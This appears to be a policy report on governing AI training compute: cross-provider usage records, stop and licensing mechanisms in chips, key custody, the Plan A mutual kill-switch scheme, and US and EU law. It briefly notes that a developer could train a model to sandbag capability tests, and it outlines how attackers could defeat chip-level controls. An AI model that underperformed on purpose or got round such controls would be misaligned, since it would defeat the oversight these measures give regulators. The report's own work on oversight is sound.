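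Providers could instead share information directly. In US banking, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets banks that have notified the Treasury voluntarily tell each other about customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism, and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. A similar rule for compute would need no new database, and Egan and Heim's warnings could serve as the grounds for sharing. A provider whose customer reached 80 per cent of a threshold would be allowed to ask other providers whether they served the same customer.

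In the example, though, nobody would have been allowed to ask before day 80, and any provider could decline to answer. Sharing records also poses a serious competition problem, because cloud providers would be telling their rivals who their biggest customers are and how much they buy. That could help providers fix prices or poach each other's business. Google, which is also an AI developer, might learn how quickly another lab's next model was progressing. Egan and Heim note that US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges. They are somewhat encouraged by a statement from US antitrust authorities that well-designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to be a problem, and they want similar guidance for compute.

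Cryptography lets the providers add up their figures without any of them revealing its own. In the example, each provider's figure is 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Each provider splits its figure into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, keeps one, and sends one to each of the other two providers.

| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A's figure | 40 | −52 | 21 | 9 |
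| Provider B's figure | −13 | 30 | −8 | 9 |
| Provider C's figure | 5 | 17 | −13 | 9 |
| Sum that each announces | 32 | −5 | 0 | 27 |

Provider B receives −52 from A and learns nothing about A's 9. The announced sums add up to 27, or 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A real system would draw the numbers from a huge range.

The providers must first find out which customers they share. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, which lets two parties learn which entries appear on both their lists and nothing about the rest. Swapping hashes of customers' names would be a poor substitute, because there are so few large AI developers that a provider could hash each one's name and check for matches.

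Even with joint computation, if only two providers serve a customer, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. To prevent this, the system could reveal only whether the total is over the threshold, and only to the regulator. Joint computation also can't detect a false input. A provider that entered 2 instead of 9 would produce a total of 20, and the computation would show no error. The regulator would need to audit each provider's figures against its usage records, which would require seeing some of those records.

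| | Central register | Sharing between providers | Joint computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns a customer's use at each provider | The regulator | The other providers, if they ask | Nobody, if the system reveals only yes or no |
| Privacy cost | One database with everyone's records | Customer names pass between companies | Small, but audits expose some records |
| Competition cost | Low unless the data leaks | High | Low, though a shared customer may become known |
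| Works without prior suspicion | Yes | No | Yes |

A register with strict access limits looks like the best starting point for a regulator that already has legal power over the providers. It is easier to build and audit than joint computation, and it would reveal a three-way split even if no one suspected it. Joint computation makes more sense between countries whose governments would not trust each other with the records.

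Whichever method a regulator chooses, the law could also forbid splitting a run to avoid a threshold. US banking law already makes it a crime to break up cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. Egan and Heim's account of that law also shows why enforcement matters. Banks largely ignored their reporting duties for more than a decade, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports.

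### Chips outside the scheme

All of these methods add up only what participating providers report. If the developer in the example rented a third of its chips and ran the rest in its own data centre, the register would show only 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Egan and Heim thought it might be desirable for large technology companies to keep the same records of their own computing, but they left the question for further research and expected that the US government would need new legal authority. A regulator with that authority could use the same record format for every operator above a certain size. The records would be less reliable because there are no bills to check them against when a company uses its own chips, so the regulator would depend more on chip inventories and physical checks.

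Providers in other countries leave a bigger gap when the threshold is lower. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s in December 2025. The 10,000 chips in the example are less than 0.1 per cent of that, so even a modest provider outside the scheme could host the missing part of the run. A US rule of November 2026 on remote access to advanced chips now requires users to be identified, but identity checks alone do not total each user's compute across providers.

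Egan and Heim fear that if the US acted alone, customers who value privacy would move to countries with looser rules. They would like an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and lists countries with weak safeguards, so that banks elsewhere take extra care with customers from those countries. The operators of a compute register could likewise ask for more evidence from a developer that also rents chips in a country that doesn't report. They would first have to learn about those rentals, probably from the developer's own declaration.

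Volunteer networks might eventually need no cloud provider. Epoch AI calculates that a network as fast as Folding@home, a project that simulated proteins on volunteers' computers, could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is twice the EU threshold, although the volunteers' machines would be much less efficient at training than their raw speed suggests. Such a network would have to recruit openly, so a regulator could watch it by reading its website.

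## Limiting or stopping a run

A regulator that learns of an illegal training run after it ends can fine the developer, but the model will already exist. To prevent that, someone has to be able to limit or stop the run before it finishes. Cloud providers can already carry out most of the orders a regulator might give, although usually only for a whole account. Researchers have also proposed controls inside the chips that would work without the operator's cooperation, but these are still designs.

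### From a warning to a shutdown

A control interface could carry six commands, listed here from the mildest to the most forceful.

| Command | What carries it out | What a provider can do now |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the customer | Account system | Send an alert when usage passes a set level |
| Require approval before continuing | Account system or job scheduler | Refuse to supply more chips, or hold jobs in a scheduler that it runs |
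| Cap chips or FLOP | Account quotas | Limit the number of chips and the chip-hours, but not FLOP directly |
| Cut links between groups of chips | Network equipment | Put servers on separate networks |
| Suspend the run | Job scheduler or servers | Stop the servers and keep the stored data |
| Shut the customer down | Account system or power supply | Close the account and reassign the chips |

Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, compare this kind of control with limits on chip exports. A government can decide who first receives an exported chip but cannot alter or stop its use afterwards. A cloud provider can refuse a whole country, drop one customer who fails an identity check, or tighten its limits when the risks change. Ansari also rates cloud access control as deployable now, but notes that a customer can move to a provider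 in a less regulated country and that the method does not cover a developer's own data centre.

Stopping one training run is harder for a cloud provider than suspending a customer's whole account. Large customers often rent whole servers and run their own scheduling software on them, so the provider can switch off the servers but cannot stop a single job. If a developer uses 16,000 chips for training and 4,000 to answer users' questions, suspending the account stops both. An order to stop one run would need a run number that appears in all parties' records, and the developer's own staff would have to carry it out. The provider could keep the power to suspend the account in case the staff refused.

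A cap on FLOP is also inexact because providers meter chip-hours. At 35 per cent utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7.9 million H100-hours. A customer that reached 50 per cent utilisation would perform 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in the same hours. A cautious regulator could assume 50 per cent and set the cap at 5.6 million hours, but a customer running at 35 per cent would then reach the cap after only 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The cap would work better as a point at which the developer must ask for approval than as an automatic stop.

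Cutting links is meant to stop chips from working together on one large model. Ansari describes a proposal that grew out of a request for comment by the US export control agency. It would limit communication outside an approved group of chips to 1 gigabyte a second. Newer training methods need less than that. In a simulation, Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo needed about a tenth as much. If each approved group held 256 chips, a 20,000-chip run would consist of 78 groups. By extrapolation from Epoch AI's trend for training over slow links, the developer would then need about 2.3 times as much compute for an equally good model, so the limit would make training more expensive but not impossible.

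A model's capabilities, as well as FLOP totals, could trigger these commands. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests requiring a developer to halt when a model reaches a measurable level of capability, such as the ability to copy itself without help. Someone with access to the model would have to issue such an order.

### Licences that run out

Some proposals would build the control into the chip so that it still worked after a sale, a theft or a change of government. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design that works like a prepaid meter. Ansari describes the design in some detail.

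1. Thousands of small security circuits spread across the chip each control a piece of logic that the chip needs. Each circuit holds a usage allowance.
2. The allowance falls as the chip computes.
3. The circuit generates a random number, which the operator sends to a licensing authority.
4. The authority signs a licence for that number, so the operator can't use an old licence again.
5. The circuit checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the chip, and adds to the allowance.
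6. If no valid licence arrives, the allowance reaches zero and the circuit blocks its piece of logic, so the chip stops working properly.

Each of these circuits uses up to 40,000 transistors, so a chip with 10,000 of them would need up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

The authority can stop a run by declining to renew its licence, without sending a stop command. The size of the allowance therefore determines how quickly a stop takes effect. A run on 20,000 H100s at 34 per cent utilisation performs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP a day. If each licence covered 30 days of work, the run could perform 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP after the authority decided to stop it, nearly twice the EU threshold. If each licence covered one day, the run would stop promptly, but a two-day failure of the authority's servers would also halt every lawful run. An allowance of about a week seems a reasonable compromise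 for ordinary regulation, though not for an emergency.

Offline licensing, a scheme that Ansari takes from a RAND report, is milder. When a chip's licence expires, its speed drops to 1 per cent of normal. A run on the 20,000 chips that would have reached 10^25 FLOP in 17 days would then take more than four and a half years. RAND likens the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for customers who pay for them.

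These designs are more vulnerable than Intel's to owners who want to break the lock. Their security circuits have no single protective case. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against attackers who measure a chip's power use to extract secrets, or disturb its voltage when it checks a licence.

### A processor that guards the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, in which a tamper-proof case holds the AI chip, its memory and a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can check them against a set of rules.

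Suppose no run may exceed 10^25 FLOP without a licence. Each guarantee processor counts its own chip's work. The processors exchange signed messages so they can add up the counts across a cluster without counting anything twice. When the total reaches the limit, they check for a valid licence and block the chips if there isn't one. An outsider could learn that the run stayed below the limit without seeing the exact total or the model.

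Petrie and colleagues would also require regular firmware updates, perhaps every three months. A guarantee processor that missed an update would block its chip. The updates could fix security flaws and change the rules, and anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments could set those rules. If someone tried to open the case, a separate circuit would erase the device's secret keys and could also blow tiny fuses that destroy the AI chip. No remote command can trigger this circuit, so a hacker could not use it to wreck a data centre.

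The design allows both fixed commitments and licences that depend on continuing approval. A fixed rule, such as a limit of 10^25 FLOP, requires no decisions during the run, which leaves less room for abuse. Licences allow a response to unforeseen dangers, but whoever grants them can use them as leverage. Petrie and colleagues also list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible baseline rules, which would presumably keep some ordinary work running whoever controlled the licences.

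They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to support simpler rules. Some of their more ambitious rules would require solving open problems. For example, guarantee processors could block training if a model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities, but a developer could train the model to do badly on the test. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much performance a chip loses when all its traffic passes through another processor. This loss matters a great deal in training because chips exchange data constantly.

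The cheapest option would be to adapt the counters already in Nvidia's chips and add a limit set by a licence. Ansari considers this design the most vulnerable to cheating, because software can access the counters, and suggests it only for domestic rules with cooperative providers.

### Which controls are ready

Ansari's 20 mechanisms fall into four levels of readiness, based mainly on whether working prototypes exist. Several appear at more than one level because some versions are easier to build than others.

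| Readiness | Monitoring and verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud records, recognising workloads with the operator's cooperation, power monitoring, trade data, inspections | Cloud access control, export controls, legal licensing and reporting |
| Near-term | Customer identity checks, software location checks, chip registries, attestation with existing commercial hardware | Limits on cluster size through outside network equipment, controls on chipmaking supplies |
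| Needs research | FLOP meters in chips, attested workloads, proof of training, flexHEG claims | Off-switches in chips, remote disabling, licences that hardware enforces |
| Speculative | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | Network limits built into chips |

The enforcement methods at the top of the table all act on people and companies, while those that act on the chip itself need research or remain speculative. Drawing on earlier work, Ansari estimates that the main chip-level mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take about four more years for enough of the new chips to reach data centres. If manufacturers started in December 2026, these controls would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, though millions of chips without them would still be in use.

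Governments can require features such as an off-switch only while a few companies, mainly TSMC, Samsung and Intel, make nearly all the advanced chips. If more countries learn to make them, buyers will be able to choose chips without an off-switch. Ansari proposes funding research on these features now, which seems sensible even for governments that have not decided whether they want the switch.

### Withholding the key to a model

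One existing control encrypts a model's weights and lets a company decide which machines may decrypt them. OPAQUE, the company that started TRACE, released an open standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest, in September 2026. It is meant for companies that let customers run a valuable model on the customers' own servers and want technical protection as well as a contract. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes how a machine gets the key. The protected software asks a key broker, a server that holds the decryption key, for a single-use challenge. The main processor, and the GPU if the company's conditions require it, answer with signed evidence of what is running. The broker checks the evidence's certificates, signatures and freshness, and whether the credentials have been revoked. If everything matches, it sends the key in a form that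 only that software can open. Otherwise it sends nothing.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Two independent builds of its software also produced identical output across 5,948 files. The public version is a weaker test because it runs both sides in one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 checks test the protocol's logic against made-up certificates and skip the GPU's cryptography. Passing them shows that the code follows its own rules, but a company would have to run a separate test on its own machines to learn whether the hardware works as required. The broker also can't distinguish a genuine signature from one made with a key stolen from a chip.

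The same idea could provide the "require approval before continuing" command. A long run has to load a checkpoint whenever it restarts. If the checkpoints were encrypted and a regulator's broker held the key, the developer could not resume after a pause without approval, even if it moved the run to another provider.

OPAQUE's standard protects a model's developer from the company that hosts the model, but a regulator overseeing training would be trying to control the developer. The developer's own software writes the checkpoints and could save an unencrypted copy. To prevent that, every machine in the run would need attested software that saves only encrypted files, and a successful exchange on one H100 is little evidence that this would work across a cluster of 20,000. Withholding a key would probably not interrupt work already in progress, since the running software has already decrypted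 what it needs.

### A switch for each superpower

The most ambitious plan for stopping chips is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommended in *AI 2040* in July 2026. Under it, the United States and China would agree to regulate advanced AI jointly. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the plan, the two countries would trace at least 98.5 per cent of existing chips and move them to data centres that both could inspect. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with their governments. Eventually, according to the blog's follow-up, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the chips would have cryptographic software that let either country halt them at any time.

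Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a deal in which American chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. The American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and the Chinese ones would be in Canada. If China caught the United States breaking the deal, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres. The United States would presumably retaliate, so each side would lose its own computing power by stopping the other's.

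Forethought, a research group sympathetic to the plan, sees three problems. First, detection might take days. Under Plan A, total computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and Forethought estimates that this would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, 25 times faster. A process that would have taken a year could be over in two weeks. Second, a cheating country might have secretly disabled the switches in its chips. Third, the country that discovered the cheating might decide not to act, because stopping its rival would wreck its own economy without helping it win the race.

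To overcome this reluctance, Forethought suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to destroy data centres when they detect a violation, without human sign-off. Removing that sign-off would also remove the last chance to catch a false alarm.

The switch would also have no effect on chips that inspectors never found. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI chips in December 2025, the missing 1.5 per cent would equal about 235,000 H100s. If one project held all of them, it could perform 10^25 FLOP in a day and a half at 35 per cent utilisation. The AI Futures Project accepts that some chips would stay hidden but calculates that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. During that time, the covert project could still train models that would fall under today's rules.

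Under *Article VII*, a stricter draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, owners would have to power off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed off. This would avoid the need for switches in the chips.

### When a lawful run stops

The most likely failure is an ordinary mistake. If a regulator connected Kimpson, Baker and Graham's simulated site meter directly to a stop command, false alarms would interrupt a site's lawful work about three times a day.

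The cost of a mistaken stop order depends mostly on how long it lasts. Suppose 20,000 H100s rent for $2 an hour each, and the developer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps of 30 seconds. A sudden stop destroys at most 50 minutes of work, worth about $33,000. If the regulator then takes three days to lift the order, the idle chips cost another $2.9 million. Checkpoints let the run resume, but a deadline for reviewing the order saves far more money.

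A stop order should give the developer a few minutes to save its work, and should guarantee that the provider will not rent the chips to anyone else during the review. Chip-level switches make this harder, since a chip that fails in the middle of a calculation may corrupt the checkpoint it is saving. The developer's software would need to read the chip's remaining allowance and save before it ran out.

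The order should also expire. A suspension might lapse after 72 hours unless an official who did not issue it reviews the evidence and renews it. Appeals could go to a small technical panel with access to the usage records, because most disputes would concern facts such as the number of chips or whether a job was training.

A run resumes when a stop order expires, but licensed chips stop working when their licence expires. If two regulators deadlocked over a licensed cluster, the one that wanted the run stopped would get its way by doing nothing. A standard could correct this by requiring licences to renew automatically unless a valid order blocks renewal, though an owner could then keep its chips running by forging or stealing the automatic renewals.

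### Who holds the keys

If chips obey a stop command, someone who steals the key can halt every lawful run. If chips need licences instead, the thief can keep forbidden runs going, but can't stop lawful runs without also blocking their licences. With the Petrie off-switch, a chip whose public key is permanently fixed might accept the thief's licences for as long as it works. FlexHEG could presumably replace the key through an update, but whoever signs the updates then holds an even more powerful key.

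The usual remedy is to require signatures from several key holders, which also protects against a government forcing one of them to cooperate. Suppose five bodies in different countries share control of licences, each chip needs a new licence every day, and each body independently fails to answer on one day in 100.

| Signatures needed for a licence | Days when failures alone stop the chips | Keys a thief needs to license a forbidden run | Refusals needed to stop a run |
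|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 1 in 10 billion | 1 | 5 |
| Three of five | 1 in about 100,000 | 3 | 3 |
| Five of five | 1 in about 20 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring three of five looks like the best of these options. If all five were required, any one government could stop the chips, and they would also stop by accident about 18 times a year. Plan A has the same structure with two parties, so either one can stop the other's chips on its own. This is deliberate, because neither country would trust a switch that needed its rival's consent, but it gives no protection against a bad decision by one side.

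Ansari classifies multi-party approval as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and the designs leave open who chooses the signatories and what happens when one stops responding.

### Who may lift a stop

Even if the signatures work, governments may disagree about whether a stop was justified. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan details how each country could cripple the other's computing but has hardly any procedure for settling disagreements before that point. In one episode of the scenario, regulators clash over a new way for AI systems to learn on the job, and the American and Chinese presidents settle the dispute through bargaining and threats. The critique contrasts this with the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system, which is supposed to produce outcomes that raw power would not.

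Another objection in the critique is that a country could use the switch for unrelated reasons. China might gain from halting AI chips everywhere if its economy came to depend on them less than America's did. Nuclear deterrence has a clear signal because radar can detect missiles, whereas a claim that someone is training dangerous AI would depend on experts who often disagree.

In a reply, the Plan A side said that it had debated how much structure to impose, and that research transparency and mutual vulnerability would be an improvement even if governments had to muddle through each dispute. It offered to adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. That is a fair answer for a scenario, but it would not satisfy a government that had to give its rival the power to stop its training runs. An agreement would need to specify at least who can lift a stop, how quickly they must decide, and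 whether the chips run in the meantime.

### Attacks on the control system

Ansari divides the attackers of chip-level controls into three groups. Companies trying to avoid fees or reports would mostly attack the software. Well-funded criminal groups could also extract keys from individual chips or disturb a chip's voltage to get past a licence check. Governments could take chips apart in laboratories and edit their circuits. Doing this to thousands of chips would be too expensive, so the greater danger is a backdoor that a government plants during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run. Ansari thinks controls need not be unbreakable, but they should cost companies and criminal groups more to break than to obey, and should leave evidence when a government breaks them.

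Regulators don't need direct access to the machines in a public cloud. They could send the provider a signed order in a standard format, stating the customer, the run, the command, the expiry time and who can lift it. The provider's staff would confirm the order through a separate channel and carry it out with their usual tools, so an attacker who forged an order would still have to fool the staff. During an hour of checking, a run on 20,000 H100s would complete only another 0.24 per cent of the EU threshold. The regulator could then use the site's power readings to see whether the chips had stopped, which matters most when the provider is also the developer.

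### Reading without control

Governments can also adopt the interface's reading functions without its control functions. The Chip Security Act, the US bill on location checks, takes this approach. Nvidia's position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill forbids such mechanisms. The wording it cites bars interpreting the bill as requiring them, which sounds weaker than a ban.

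A read-only interface has no command key to steal and no switch for another government to use. The regulator can still fine a developer, go to court, or ask the provider to suspend the account. Whether that is quick enough depends on the run. A regulator with daily readings and the legal power to order a stop would have time to act against the 20,000-chip example. A run using all of New Carlisle could pass the EU threshold between two readings, so its developer would need approval before starting.

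## Who may use the interface, and under what rules

A US cloud provider might break the law by giving a regulator its customers' usage records. Companies generally may not disclose customer content or records to the government, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, a release from Representative Josh Gottheimer's office. A verifier therefore needs a law or the customer's consent to read the records, and further authority to stop a training run. As of early December 2026, no rule gives a regulator both powers over AI training in general.

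| Rule | Status | What a government could read | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The developer's notice and documents | The release of a model |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports on large runs and clusters | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The developer's safety plans and incident reports | Nothing |
| US rule on remote access to chips | In force since 19 November 2026 | Customer checks and some chip shipments | Unlicensed supply to companies from restricted countries |
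| White House accord | Voluntary | Nothing | Nothing |

### Duties on developers

Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. The developer may still argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. These powers apply to the developer, and the Commission has no matching right to a cloud provider's records. Withdrawing a model from the market also does not stop a training run that is still under way.

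The Commission can change the threshold, but Ansari notes that the Act contains no formula for doing so. One group of researchers that Ansari cites wants to raise it to 10^26. A usage record would still be useful after such a change if it gave the actual total, rather than only stating whether a run passed the limit.

Executive Order 14110 came closer to an interface, because it also put duties on the companies that host the chips. They had to report clusters with a speed above 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that speed takes 100,000 H100 chips at peak, and at 35 per cent utilisation such a cluster would pass the EU threshold in a little over three days. A developer with 90,000 chips at each of three sites would have fallen below the cluster threshold at all of them.

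The Commerce Department followed the order with a proposed rule, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* (2024) summarises. US cloud providers would have had to identify their foreign customers and report any transaction that could lead to the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks. Ansari takes the order as evidence that compute reporting is administratively workable, but accepts that nobody tested the reports against a company that wanted to mislead. Even with that caveat, the conclusion seems generous, because the order lasted 15 months and the rule for cloud providers was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order.

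California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, which leaves out most of the Claude models of 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as one in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and state bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The claims that state bodies check are about risk, though, and SB 53 gives the state no routine access to cloud providers' records, so California mostly has to take a developer's word on whether a model is large enough to be covered.

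### The American rule on rented chips

The Commerce Department's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the site will provide a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule went on display on 16 November 2026 and took effect on 19 November.

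"Significant" means more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP), according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). TPP is the export rules' performance rating, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. At 35 per cent utilisation, that many chips would need more than 14 months to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the limit is far below the size of a leading training run.

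Under the rule, an overseas data centre checks its customers, including their indirect owners, and the chip supplier has to obtain and keep records of those checks. The Associated Press (2026) summarised this more simply as a requirement for the data centres to identify their end users. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if the data centre refuses to share the records, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. The law firm adds that the rule also covers a customer outside China that trains models on behalf of a Chinese company. Data centres that were already providing this much computing to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

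Suppliers must report much less than they must record. Those that ship chips to US-owned companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil without a licence must send the government a monthly report listing the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. A supplier may also claim an exemption for chips that only run recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, by filing the customer's name, the TPP provided and the checks performed. This filing is the closest thing in the rule to a usage record. Neither the report nor the filing describes a training run, and TPP measures the chips' processing capacity per second, not their actual use.

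The rule also has a version of the splitting problem. A data centre must add up computing across "linked" sites, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Three unconnected providers could each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company and stay under the limit. Together the 2,100 chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in about five months. The government could argue that a joint run linked the sites, but it would first have to find out about the run.

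The rule may not survive a legal challenge. The same bureau previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau also lobbied for a bill to give it this authority, apparently assuming it did not already have it.

### Bills before Congress

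The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, NDTV Profit reported.

The Cloud Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced with John Moolenaar, would let cloud providers tell the Commerce Department when they suspect that customers linked to US adversaries are misusing their services. Reporting would be voluntary, so a provider that earned a lot from a suspicious customer could choose not to report it. A stricter draft, which the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published in January, would have required providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and pass the results to the intelligence agencies.

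Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in July, in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, that the House bill would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky AI models. The power as announced applies to models, so using it on a training run would mean treating an unfinished model as a model.

None of these three bills was among the chip bills that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach to the annual defence package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* lists those as the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. The AI Overwatch Act includes provisions against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, so if it passes, it may achieve part of the Remote Access Security Act's purpose. Bills that fail to pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce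 them.

### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 has four layers: a company's own controls on its models, an internal team that tests those controls, an external auditor that tests them again, and an independent board committee that receives the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties or supervising agency, and the National Law Review notes that companies need not publish the audits.

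On 3 December the signatories met members of the administration's AI task force and set dates. Reuters reported that the deadline for both the internal team and the hiring of the auditor is 31 December. The companies agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have the board committees meet by then.

These commitments cover model safety but not compute records, so an auditor could complete the whole programme without learning how many chips trained the model. The accord is still useful groundwork, because each leading developer should have an outside auditor by January, and a later law could widen that auditor's job.

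### Accrediting the auditors

The accord leaves open who counts as an auditor and how independent the auditor must be. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is more specific. It proposes independent verification organisations overseen by the Commerce Department, according to *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The largest developers would face audits twice a year and fines of up to $1 million a day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

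By November, Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, another bill she had written with Obernolte, and might advance it alone. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. An auditor would struggle to assess this without records of how the company divides its compute.

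The US government already relies on private inspectors for chips. A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security sets conditions for certain exports, including that a qualified outside laboratory review every shipment to confirm what the chips can do. NIST also runs a programme that accredits laboratories, among them those that test encryption products for government use. A similar programme for compute auditors might work like this:

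1. The accrediting body gives a candidate the records of a test cluster into which it has planted errors, such as missing jobs, a false chip count or training logged as idle time. The candidate has to find them.
2. The candidate discloses its financial interests and gives up any shares in, or consulting work for, the companies it would audit.
3. The regulator assigns auditors to operators and pays them from a common fund to which all operators contribute.
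4. The accrediting body repeats a sample of finished audits and can withdraw accreditation.

The third step goes further than the rules for financial auditing. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board in 2002 to register and inspect the auditors of public companies, and barred those auditors from selling many other services to their clients. But companies still choose and pay their own auditors. This conflict of interest is a bigger problem with compute, because so few companies train leading models that an auditor that lost one client might lose a sixth of its business.

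Secrecy is another obstacle. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Gottheimer thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency access to models, and to information about their training, before release. A compute auditor needs to know less than someone testing a model for dangerous abilities, but an operator that runs military work on the same cluster would still object that the auditor lacks clearance.

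### What an auditor could see

Access could widen as doubts grow, so that most audits never come near a company's code.

| Situation | What the auditor sees | What the regulator receives |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, every month | Usage records and the chip inventory | Names and totals of customers above the threshold |
| Spot check, without notice | Scheduling logs, power readings, chips picked at random | The number of chip-hours that nobody can explain |
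| Unexplained discrepancy | Hashes of jobs, and the result of rerunning chosen segments in a trusted facility | Whether the rerun matched |
| Suspected concealment | Documents and interviews, under a court order | Evidence for a penalty or a stop order |

The regulator receives less than the auditor in each of the first three cases. Software could do most of the routine work through a read-only account. The auditor's own tools would never hold weights or training data, because any rerun happens in the trusted facility.

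A law would have to authorise each kind of disclosure explicitly. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected to the 2024 proposal for cloud providers partly on this ground. It argued in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that the Stored Communications Act forbids providers to give the government subscriber details without a subpoena or other legal process, and that the Department of Commerce could not override the act with a rule. Contracts are a quicker route. Katten advises data centre owners to write audit, suspension and termination rights into their agreements, and to track the total computing they allocate to each group of related customers across linked sites. A customer who signed such an agreement would have consented to much of what an interface needs.

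### Who could write the standard

Someone also has to publish the format. The most likely publishers differ in who makes their decisions and in how much a government can do with the format.

| Body | Who decides | Speed | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | US government staff, after public comment | One year for its Cybersecurity Framework, nearly eight for encryption that resists quantum computers | Some standards bind federal agencies |
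| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies, with one vote each | Often about three years | Voluntary, but trade rules encourage governments to use them |
| ETSI | Member companies, public bodies and researchers, many of them European | Quick for specifications that need only a committee's approval | EU law can give its formal standards legal effect |
| IETF | Any individual who takes part, by rough consensus | About four years for its attestation vocabulary and six for its token | None until a law or contract cites them |
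| DMTF | Member companies | About a year from the announcement of Redfish to version 1.0 | None by itself |
| Linux Foundation | The companies and programmers in each project | Fast, though TRACE is still an early draft | None by itself |

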